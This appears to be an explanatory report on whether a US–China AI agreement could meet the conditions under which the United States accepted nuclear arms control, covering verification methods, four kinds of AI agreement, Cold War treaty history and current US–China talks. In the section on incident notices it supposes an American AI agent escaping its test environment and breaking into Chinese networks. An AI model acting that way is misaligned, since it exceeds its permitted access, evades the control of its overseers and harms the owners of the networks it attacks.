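# Would AI agreements meet the conditions under which the United States accepted arms control?

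## What has the United States accepted before, and what would an AI agreement ask of it?

In arms control, rival states agree to limit certain weapons, or the activities that produce them, and settle on some way of checking each other. The United States has practiced it since the early 1960s, mostly with the Soviet Union and later Russia. It has sometimes accepted foreign inspectors on its own soil. Soviet and then Russian inspectors stood watch outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah for thirteen years, and international inspectors still visit privately owned American chemical plants. But it has also rejected agreements that its own diplomats helped negotiate. Officials and scholars now ask whether the United States could reach a comparable agreement on AI, above all with China, the other leading developer.

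Explanations of why the United States accepted arms control usually include five conditions. The United States faced a peer rival, one close enough in capability that its restraint was worth making concessions for, and that rival accepted the same limits. The two sides were mutually vulnerable, meaning that each could suffer unacceptable harm that it could not prevent on its own. The limits applied to objects that an outsider could count. The industry that made or used the technology supported the agreement, or at least did not fight it. Finally, the president could put together a bargain that the Senate would approve.

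### Treaty, executive agreement and political commitment

Under the Constitution, the president makes treaties with the Senate's advice and consent, which takes two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement needs only a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or no vote if the president concludes it on his own authority. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) points out that SALT I, the first American–Soviet deal on long-range nuclear arms, combined a treaty with an executive agreement in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defense, and the executive agreement capped offensive missiles.

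A president has less freedom to make agreements about weapons than about most other subjects. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, only a treaty or an act of Congress can oblige the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a ceiling on a private company's AI training would count as a limit on armaments, since nobody was considering such ceilings in 1961. A ceiling would probably need a statute anyway, because the government would have to enforce it on companies.

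A political commitment, which is a government's promise without legal force, can still matter. In the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92, Washington pledged to withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons overseas, and Moscow pledged to take non-strategic nuclear weapons off its surface ships. Fella and colleagues credit these unilateral pledges with significant cuts in the stockpiles, but add that confidence in such promises is hard to sustain without verification.

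The same paper describes treaties as the most stable form of agreement, because states find it comparatively hard to leave a treaty once they have ratified it. The American record supports this only in part. The ABM Treaty did shape missile-defense policy for more than two decades. But presidents took the United States out of that treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, each time on six months' notice and without a Senate vote. Any government considering an AI agreement with the United States would have to take into account how easily the next president could withdraw from it.

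### How each side checks the other

The least intrusive form of verification is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and other remote sensors, used without entering the other side's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 relied on these alone. They were enough for nuclear tests in the open air because distant sensors can detect the flash and radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion. SALT I relied on satellites, so each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its launchers. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a state has, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

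Data exchange fills part of that gap. Each government gives the other a list of its weapons and their locations, then reports any changes. Even though the suspected party writes the list, the list gives the other side an exact claim to test. If a satellite or a visiting inspector finds a missile where the list has none, the discrepancy is evidence of a violation, and nobody has to prove how many missiles exist in total.

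On-site inspection means sending people into the other side's facilities. The INF Treaty of 1987 first brought American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile bases, and it posted monitors at the gates of one factory in each country. Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, inspectors arrived at short notice, chose a missile at a declared base and counted the warheads on it. The hosts covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. This was a practical way to handle the transparency–security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets a rival could exploit. The Chemical Weapons Convention extends inspection to civilian industry. Companies declare their work with certain chemicals, and inspectors from an international organization in The Hague visit the plants.

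Verification grew more stringent over the decades, though Fella and colleagues note exceptions. New START allowed fewer inspections a year than START I, and its inspections covered less. The main cases are listed below, with the year of signature unless marked otherwise.

| Agreement | Year | Object limited | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National technical means | In force; testing moved underground |
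| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Launchers for long-range land- and submarine-based missiles | National technical means | Lapsed in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Missile-defense systems | National technical means | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Data exchange, on-site inspection, factory monitors | Parties destroyed 2,692 missiles; United States withdrew in 2019 |
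| START I | 1991 | Long-range missiles and bombers and their warheads | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means | Both arsenals shrank; expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them | Declarations, inspection of military and private sites | In force; United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023 |
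| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Worldwide sensor network, on-site inspection | Senate rejected it in 1999; never entered into force |
| Biological Weapons Convention protocol | 2001 (draft) | No new object; checks on the 1972 ban on biological weapons | Declarations, site visits, investigations | United States rejected it; negotiations collapsed |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | Data exchange, up to 18 inspections a year, national technical means | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

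### After New START

No agreement now limits the number of American or Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Before New START expired, Russia offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for at least another year, without the monitoring. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the United States had given no formal answer when Fella and colleagues wrote in December 2025.

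Since then, leaders have only discussed holding talks. At his September 2026 summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump argued for arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China, according to The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026). On 19 November, the three countries' leaders issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration is a political commitment to keep talking and does not replace New START's ceilings or inspections. China has long maintained that its arsenal is too small to justify the constraints that bind the two larger powers.

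Someone negotiating an AI agreement in late 2026 cannot point to working limits and inspections between the United States and its main nuclear rival, as a negotiator could in 2015, when New START was in force.

### Four kinds of AI agreement

An "AI treaty" could be any of several agreements that would require very different things of the United States. Four kinds cover most of the possibilities, and each has a rough precedent in nuclear arms control.

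The weakest agreement is an incident notice, under which each side tells the other of serious AI incidents but accepts no limit on what it builds. Washington and Moscow signed a similar agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. The United States would have to decide which AI incidents count as serious and find a way to learn about them. Unlike nuclear weapons, many of the most capable AI systems belong to companies rather than governments, so the government could pass on only what companies reported or its own agencies noticed. A notice would also reveal information about American capabilities. If an American AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Chinese networks, the United States could promptly tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, but doing so would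 also reveal roughly what the agent could do.

Under a declaration agreement, each side declares its training runs above a set size and lets the other side monitor them, with no limit on size. A training run is the process that produces a model, and its size is usually measured by training compute, the total number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieve 40% of that speed in practice, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The United States once had a similar domestic rule under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

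Reporting to one's own government is a much smaller step than reporting to a rival. A declaration agreement would require the United States to make companies disclose their training runs, share the results with China and accept some form of monitoring at or around American data centers. Chinese analysts could use the dates and sizes of the runs to work out how much computing power each American laboratory has and when to expect its next model. The nearest precedent is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange information about their conventional forces and host inspections without reducing those forces.

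A compute cap adds a limit on how much computation any training run may use. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 similarly banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons but not smaller ones. A cap would require the United States to forbid its companies from carrying out training runs that are now legal and that they regard as the way to stay ahead. The United States would have to reveal everything that a declaration agreement reveals, and also help to prove that nobody had carried out a larger run in secret or split one into parts that each fell under the limit. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computation yields, also rises as methods improve, so the same cap would allow more capable models over time.

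A halt would stop the development of more capable frontier models until the parties had met agreed conditions. It most resembles the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans an activity instead of limiting it and which the Senate rejected. The parties would need a definition of "more capable" that engineers could apply before a model exists. They would also have to agree on who decides whether the conditions for resuming have been met, a decision that a permanent ban does not require. Monitoring large training runs would not be enough, because models also improve through better methods and further training of existing systems. Inspectors might therefore ask to see research plans, experiments and code, which are among the things American companies guard most closely.

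### Where the American–Chinese talks stand

So far the two governments have only discussed the incident notice and exchanged general views. Their previous official dialogue on AI was in May 2024. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

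Both governments published an account of what the leaders then agreed. The White House released a fact sheet on 26 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, but here it is Trump's preferred word for AI. The Chinese release, which Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarizes, contains the same two items under the name of a China–US AI dialogue. It adds that the two militaries will sign a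 memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The readouts match on substance but give little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The value of an incident notice depends on the answers to both questions.

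Bessent discussed the subject again in November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. The fullest quotations are in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He described the dialogue as already under way, but said the two governments were still establishing the channel, which would let either promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That goes a little beyond incident notices, but sharing testing methods is still far short of declaring training runs.

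Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. His words, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, allow two readings. In one sentence he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in another he limited the rule to launching a "major military operation." The broad version would cover even a single drone's choice of target, while the narrow one would leave most battlefield uses alone and require very little of either military.

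No text settles which he meant. According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two sides should ensure AI always remains under human control. The two countries reached a narrower and clearer understanding in 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

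Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The phrase could cover anything from shared testing methods to a compute cap, and nothing made public so far suggests the guardrails would be as demanding as a cap.

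American export controls on chips, by contrast, limit China's computing power and not America's. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in other countries. A compute cap would rest on reciprocity, with each side accepting a limit because the other accepts a comparable one. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing whom Global Times quoted after Trump's press conference, thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That fairly describes the American position to date, and an incident notice is consistent with it.

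Lonergan, in an essay for War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defense and strategy, thinks these talks are not arms control. The September measures would not restrain innovation in either country or alter the balance of AI power between them, and they come without verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate so that they avoid an accidental war. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

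Lonergan argues for settling for such measures partly because anything stronger would be hard to achieve. The great powers show little interest in new arms control, cheating is hard to detect when the technology is general-purpose, and states that do not yet know what AI will be worth militarily will hesitate to give any of it up. Lonergan also acknowledges that voluntary measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, and that negotiating can become an end in itself.

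The classification seems right, but more because there is no limit than because there is no verification. SALT I had no inspectors but was still arms control because it set limits. By that test, a declaration agreement would be a confidence-building measure however intrusive its monitoring, and a compute cap would be arms control even if it were verified only by satellite.

Confidence-building sometimes leads to limits on weapons. SALT I came nine years after the hotline, and Fella and colleagues trace the INF Treaty to the summit at which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held a structured dialogue on nuclear risks for more than fifteen years, and it has produced little besides technical exchanges and some coordination of their reporting.

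## Why did the United States say yes to some agreements and no to others?

Scholars disagree about why some talks between Washington and Moscow produced binding limits and others produced nothing. Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about what causes wars. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that each belief implies a different purpose for arms control. People who think certain weapons cause wars want to limit those weapons so that neither side gains by attacking. People who blame aggressive governments want agreements that weaken those governments. People who blame arms manufacturers and military establishments want disarmament, and will accept a small treaty as a step toward it. Maurer finds that presidents seldom settled on one of these purposes, because they needed support from people who disagreed about them.

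Historians disagree about whether the United States signed arms control treaties to seek stability or to gain an advantage. Newer work explains the timing of the treaties by domestic politics on both sides.

### Stability

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could end up in a nuclear war that neither wanted. Missiles were so fast and destructive that whichever side fired first might destroy much of the other's arsenal before it could be launched. Each government would therefore keep its forces ready to fire at short notice and would see the other doing the same. In a crisis, either government might attack only because it expected the other to attack.

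The strength of this temptation depends on the weapons. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. An attacker that fired all its missiles would destroy 50 enemy missiles and have none left. If each missile carries ten warheads, both governments have a reason to fire first, because an attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 20 of its own and still have 80.

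*Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) says that Schelling and Halperin proposed limiting weapons suited to a surprise attack and favoring those that could survive one and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines. They also saw a case for banning missile defenses, because stability, in the sense that neither side is tempted to strike first, depends on mutual vulnerability. A defense too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that a victim had left, which would make striking first more attractive.

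The ABM Treaty fits the argument closely. It banned nationwide missile defenses and so left both populations exposed to retaliation. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, defended the 1972 agreements before Congress on those grounds.

The rest of SALT I fits badly. It capped launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried. The United States was ahead in multiple warheads and had declined to trade them away. It deployed them on land-based missiles in 1970, four years before the Soviet Union did. As warheads multiplied under the cap, each side had more of them to aim at each target, which is the unstable situation in the example above. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had gone wrong by counting weapons while ignoring accuracy and speed.

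Stability also explains little about the treaties of the 1960s. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), Cameron traces the Limited Test Ban Treaty largely to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. The treaty banned open-air tests, without which a country would find it much harder to develop its first nuclear weapons. West Germany's signature therefore reassured the Soviet Union, which was expected to leave West Berlin alone in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of a similar fear about a larger number of countries. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany could soon build nuclear weapons, and one of them, China, tested its first in October 1964. Despite their rivalry, both superpowers stood to lose influence if many other states acquired the bomb.

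The stability argument predicts that a country that is ahead will accept equal limits, and will give up even a weapon in which it leads if that weapon makes a first strike tempting. American officials did not talk about the test ban in those terms. McNamara told senators that the ban might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty still allowed.

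### Advantage

Much of Maurer's account of how the Nixon administration arrived at the ABM Treaty concerns the pursuit of advantage, even though the treaty looks like the best evidence that the United States sought stability. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce missile defenses the Soviet Union could not match. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

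Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system any time soon. They then supported a strict treaty, since it would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites that Congress had been willing to fund for the United States. Smith and the State Department also wanted low limits, because they thought missile defenses were dangerous no matter who built them. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed limiting each country to one or two sites, and the Soviet side accepted low limits in principle.

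Laird and Packard soon regretted the offer. When senators showed some interest that summer in defending missile fields in the Midwest, the two men wanted more sites, and in 1971 the Defense Department pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, finally decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equality.

The Defense Department still gained a lot from the final text. The treaty let each side keep testing certain defenses, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify, and it allowed research on new kinds. It also let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that Smith's camp and the Soviet delegation thought unnecessary. Supporters of missile defense could therefore regard the treaty as a pause. By the late 1990s, many of them thought the technology was ready. Russia refused the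 changes that the Clinton administration asked for, and George W. Bush then used the withdrawal clause.

Cameron finds firmer evidence of advantage in START I, because he can compare each side's opening demands in 1985 with the 1991 treaty. In 1980 the Soviet Union had about 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos, while the United States had 24% of its warheads on land-based missiles and half at sea. American negotiators argued that large land-based missiles with many warheads were uniquely destabilizing. Schelling and Halperin's reasoning gives that argument some support. But American submarine missiles were also becoming accurate enough to destroy silos, and the negotiators proposed no comparable limit on them.

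The treaty halved the number of SS-18s, the heaviest Soviet missiles, from 308 to 154, and banned new heavy types. Its main limits did not cover sea-launched cruise missiles, an American strength. Each government only declared how many nuclear-armed ones it planned to deploy, up to 880, with no verification. The treaty also counted each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles as carrying ten, although a B-52 could hold 20. The United States could deploy 3,000 of these missiles and have only 1,500 count toward its ceiling of 6,000 warheads. The treaty undercounted missiles on Soviet bombers in a similar way, but Soviet analysts did not expect their country to build enough missiles to take full advantage of this. They calculated that the treaty would let the United States deploy more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380.

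The Soviet Union clearly won only one of the five main disputes that Cameron follows, over mobile land-based missiles, and it had to accept restrictions that made those missiles easier to find. It also dropped its demand to link START I to new limits on American missile defense.

This evidence doesn't explain why the Soviet Union signed. Mikhail Gorbachev knew he was conceding more, and complained that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds." But he thought both countries could destroy each other whatever the exact balance of weapons, and he wanted to control the arms race so that he could reform the economy. A leader who cared more about the balance might have refused the same terms.

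The advantage argument also does not easily explain why the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The United States had carried out more nuclear tests than any other country, so a permanent ban would have made it hard for others to catch up. The argument is also prone to hindsight, since governments rarely sign agreements they expect to harm them and a historian can therefore find some advantage in almost any treaty. START I is persuasive evidence because Cameron can show what each side initially asked for.

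A leading power that acts on this logic will offer to limit what its rival does best, keep its own best technology out of the agreement and insist on a way to withdraw. It will rarely limit a technology in which it leads unless domestic politics prevent it from exploiting that lead, as Congress did with Safeguard.

### Political change at home

Stability and advantage don't explain the timing of agreements very well. American officials wanted to reduce Soviet heavy missiles from the 1970s onward, but didn't obtain the cut until 1991. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) proposes that agreements become more likely when political change makes an adversary harder to predict. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

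She argues that a government's decision to sign depends on how tempted it thinks its rival is to cheat. A government that is almost certain its rival would cheat will not sign, and one that is almost certain its rival would show restraint anyway does not need a formal agreement. A new leader or serious unrest in the rival state makes either belief less certain. A government that had relied on informal restraint may then hedge by writing down the understanding and adding light monitoring. One that had expected cheating may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections.

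An invented example shows why doubt can help. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state. If the rival cheats, the state loses 30 without inspections but only 2 with them, because inspectors discover the cheating early. The inspections themselves subtract 3, partly in money and partly in the secrets they expose, a loss that Vaynman has analyzed with Andrew Coe. The table shows the state's expected gain or loss at three levels of suspicion.

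| Believed chance that the rival will cheat | Agreement without inspections | Agreement with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −26 | −3.8 |
| 50% | −10 | +1 |
| 10% | +6 | +5.8 |

If the rival has a 90% chance of cheating, the state refuses an agreement with or without inspections. At 50%, it would still refuse one without inspections, but inspections make an agreement worth having even though the rival remains untrustworthy. At 10%, the drawbacks of inspections slightly outweigh their benefits.

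Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan and his advisers met to settle how much verification to demand, and the advisers argued over whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan too, and had noted his falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 midterm elections. The two leaders signed the treaty that December. The evidence is weaker for the Soviet side, where Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of the leaders' thinking are scarce.

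Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which has the same title as the book, also tests the argument statistically on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, she found that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. Their effect on monitoring depended on how the two states had got along before, as her argument predicts. In the book, Vaynman also applies the argument to India and Pakistan in 1999, Egypt and Israel in 1979, and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, so her evidence does not come only from the Cold War.

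A pattern across many pairs of states explains little about any particular American decision. Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union for more than seven years when he signed SALT I, though Nixon had been in office for only ten months when the talks began. Political change can also end a negotiation, as when a new American administration rejected the bioweapons protocol in 2001. We also cannot use the argument to predict which weapons an agreement will cover or who will gain from it.

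In Vaynman's account, being ahead has no special importance. A leading power that expects its rival to cheat should hold off on an agreement until the rival's politics become hard to predict, then ask for strong inspections. That chance may not come if the rival's leadership and policies stay the same for a long time.

### Does arms control fail when states need it most?

Some strategists doubt that arms control achieves much. Colin Gray, whose *House of Cards* (1992) is the best-known statement of this view, often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) similarly argues that the United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France but has no use for them. It might have a use for limits on Russia or China, but those governments arm themselves to overturn an international order that the United States wants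 to preserve. On this view, weapons result from a political conflict that no treaty about weapons will resolve.

Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, offers two main pieces of evidence. First, American officials expected the ABM Treaty to reduce the Soviet Union's incentive to build large offensive forces, but the biggest Soviet buildup of missiles that could attack American nuclear forces came after the treaty. Second, Moscow repeatedly broke its agreements. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the case back to the naval treaties of the 1920s. She argues that the United States observes even the spirit of an agreement, while its adversaries ignore the terms they find inconvenient.

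SALT I left both sides free to add warheads, and the United States did so first. The buildup shows that officials expected too much from a narrow agreement, but it is weak evidence that the Soviet Union would have ignored a broader one.

The evidence of cheating is stronger, but Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that cheating did not prevent later agreements. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty and broke parts of SALT II. The United States negotiated the INF Treaty and began work on START I while those violations were unresolved. Egel and Vaynman argue that a government does not have to trust its rival, as long as it thinks the rival also benefits from the agreement. A treaty can be useful even when one side is violating it. Flights under the Open Skies Treaty gave the United States important information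 about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, although Russia was violating the treaty.

Egel and Vaynman cite the INF Treaty as an agreement made while relations were tense. A follower of Gray could reply that relations were already thawing when it was signed in December 1987. The arguments in Reagan's hotel room count against that reply, because his advisers did not know whether a thaw was under way. SALT I is also hard for the skeptics to explain, because Nixon signed it less than three weeks after ordering the mining of the main port of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. If every agreement counts as proof that relations were good enough, no case could show that Gray was wrong.

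The skeptics also tend to assume that American negotiators get the worse deal. In a foreword to Dodge's study, Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute that published it, describes a nearly unbroken record of failure. START I does not fit that description if Cameron is right about who made the concessions. But the Soviet leader who agreed to it wanted relief from the competition, and Gray and Trachtenberg have a point when they warn against expecting the same from a government that thinks it is winning.

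### The cases and the five conditions

The table below checks 14 American decisions against the five conditions from the previous section. "Present" under industry means the companies or laboratories concerned supported the agreement or did not fight it. "Untested" means the United States refused a proposal before industry or the Senate had to take a position. The table leaves out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly limited other countries' weapons.

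| Proposal or agreement | Did the United States accept? | Peer rival under the same limits | Mutual vulnerability | Countable objects | Industry support | Senate bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Present |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Present | Partly | Absent | Present | Present |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Present |
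| SALT II, 1979 | Signed, never ratified | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Keeping space-based missile defense in the laboratory, 1986 | No | Absent | Present | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Binding cap on sea-launched cruise missiles, 1986–91 | No | Absent | Present | Partly | Untested | Untested |
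| START I, 1991 | Yes | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Yes, as a political commitment | Partly | Present | Absent | Present | Not needed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Present | Present |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Signed, rejected by the Senate | Present | Present | Partly | Partly | Absent |
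| Biological Weapons Convention protocol, 2001 | No | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Untested |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Yes | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Present |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |

The table has only 14 cases, and most involve the same rival and the same kind of weapon, so they are not independent tests. The coding is a matter of judgment, and another reader could reasonably change several entries. For example, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has "present" under peer rival because Russia had a comparable arsenal, but the United States had much more test data, and someone who gave that more weight would write "partly." The table also cannot include agreements that nobody proposed because everyone knew the United States would refuse.

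Mutual vulnerability is at least partly present in every row, including all the refusals. It may well be necessary for any serious nuclear agreement, but it cannot explain why the United States accepted some and rejected others. Vulnerability can lead a government to seek either a limit on weapons or a technology that would protect it. Reagan knew that the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, and concluded that he should build a defense.

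The Senate column is partly circular, because the clearest evidence that a president could put together a bargain is that the Senate approved the treaty. SALT II is still informative. It met the other four conditions, but President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States still stayed within the treaty's limits until 1986. Dodge complains that the United States has likewise continued to observe the test ban's terms since the Senate voted it down. Without Senate approval, the United States may still restrain itself, but it cannot bind the next president or hold the other side to a ratified treaty.

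Industry's influence is hard to judge from this record. In most of the nuclear cases, the government was the manufacturers' only customer and could offer them other work. Only the agreements on chemical and biological weapons involved regular inspections of ordinary commercial companies. Chemical makers lobbied for the chemical weapons agreement and the United States joined it, while drug companies objected to the bioweapons protocol and the United States rejected it. But the two cases differed in many other ways, so they do not prove that industry decided the outcome.

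Many agreements have no means of checking compliance, which suggests that an agreement may not need to cover objects that can be counted. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Some treaties have an independent body that checks compliance. Others rely only on states to report on themselves or raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

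These figures come from a two-day research workshop and are a rough guide. Wan and colleagues include SALT in the era of independent inspection, for example, although SALT I relied on each side's own satellites. They infer that verification requires mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. But American officials demanded inspections under the INF Treaty because they doubted Soviet intentions, which suggests that trust is the wrong word.

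More important, the average hides a difference in how much governments valued what they were giving up. Where the United States accepted limits without reliable counting, it had usually lost interest in the weapons already. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention that banned them. The short-range nuclear weapons that President George H. W. Bush withdrew in 1991 had lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact collapsed. President George W. Bush announced the cuts that became the Moscow Treaty before Russia had agreed to anything in return, and the treaty had no verification of its own. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985. The United States loses little by giving up weapons it doesn't want, and this can make up for weak verification or the lack of an equal rival. The value of the weapon to the United States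 is therefore a sixth condition, which the usual list omits.

When the United States limited weapons it still wanted, as in SALT I, the INF Treaty, START I and New START, it could count them, and its rival had comparable ones. The same was true of atmospheric tests in 1963. Where American officials thought they were well ahead, they refused limits. The Soviet Union offered equal limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, but American officials privately concluded that the missile was too valuable to trade away. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told colleagues in 1988 that the Soviets wanted to limit it because they could not match the technology. Reagan refused to confine space-based missile defense to the laboratory even when Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive missiles in exchange.

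The ABM Treaty is a partial exception, since Laird and Packard believed that the United States led in missile defense too. But the Soviet Union already had a working system around Moscow, and the Senate had made it doubtful that the United States would build a large one. Domestic opposition therefore gave the United States some of the reason to accept limits that an equal rival gave it in other cases.

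START I is a harder case because it is unclear whether the Soviet Union was still a peer. When Gorbachev signed the treaty in July 1991, his country could still destroy the United States, but its economy was failing and it could not keep up in stealth aircraft or cruise missiles. If the Soviet Union was a peer, every agreement in which the United States limited weapons it valued was with a peer. If it was not, a rival well behind in technology can still have something the United States will make concessions to reduce, as the Soviet Union did in 1991 with its 308 heavy missiles.

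## Is China close enough for its restraint to be worth American restraint?

In an arms control agreement, the United States gives up an option in return for its rival's restraint. That restraint is worth little if the rival could not have used the option anyway. The INF Treaty, for example, was valuable to the United States because the Soviet Union already had hundreds of medium-range missiles to give up.

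China's restraint becomes more valuable to the United States as Chinese AI laboratories catch up with American ones. Suppose American laboratories are about to build a model that could carry out a major cyberattack without human help, and Chinese laboratories are six months behind. If only the Americans stop, the model appears in China six months later, but if both stop, it does not appear. If China were five years behind, the United States could get most of the same delay by slowing its own companies, without inspectors or concessions.

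Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 run from almost nothing to about eight months. The gap in computing power is much wider.

### General capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

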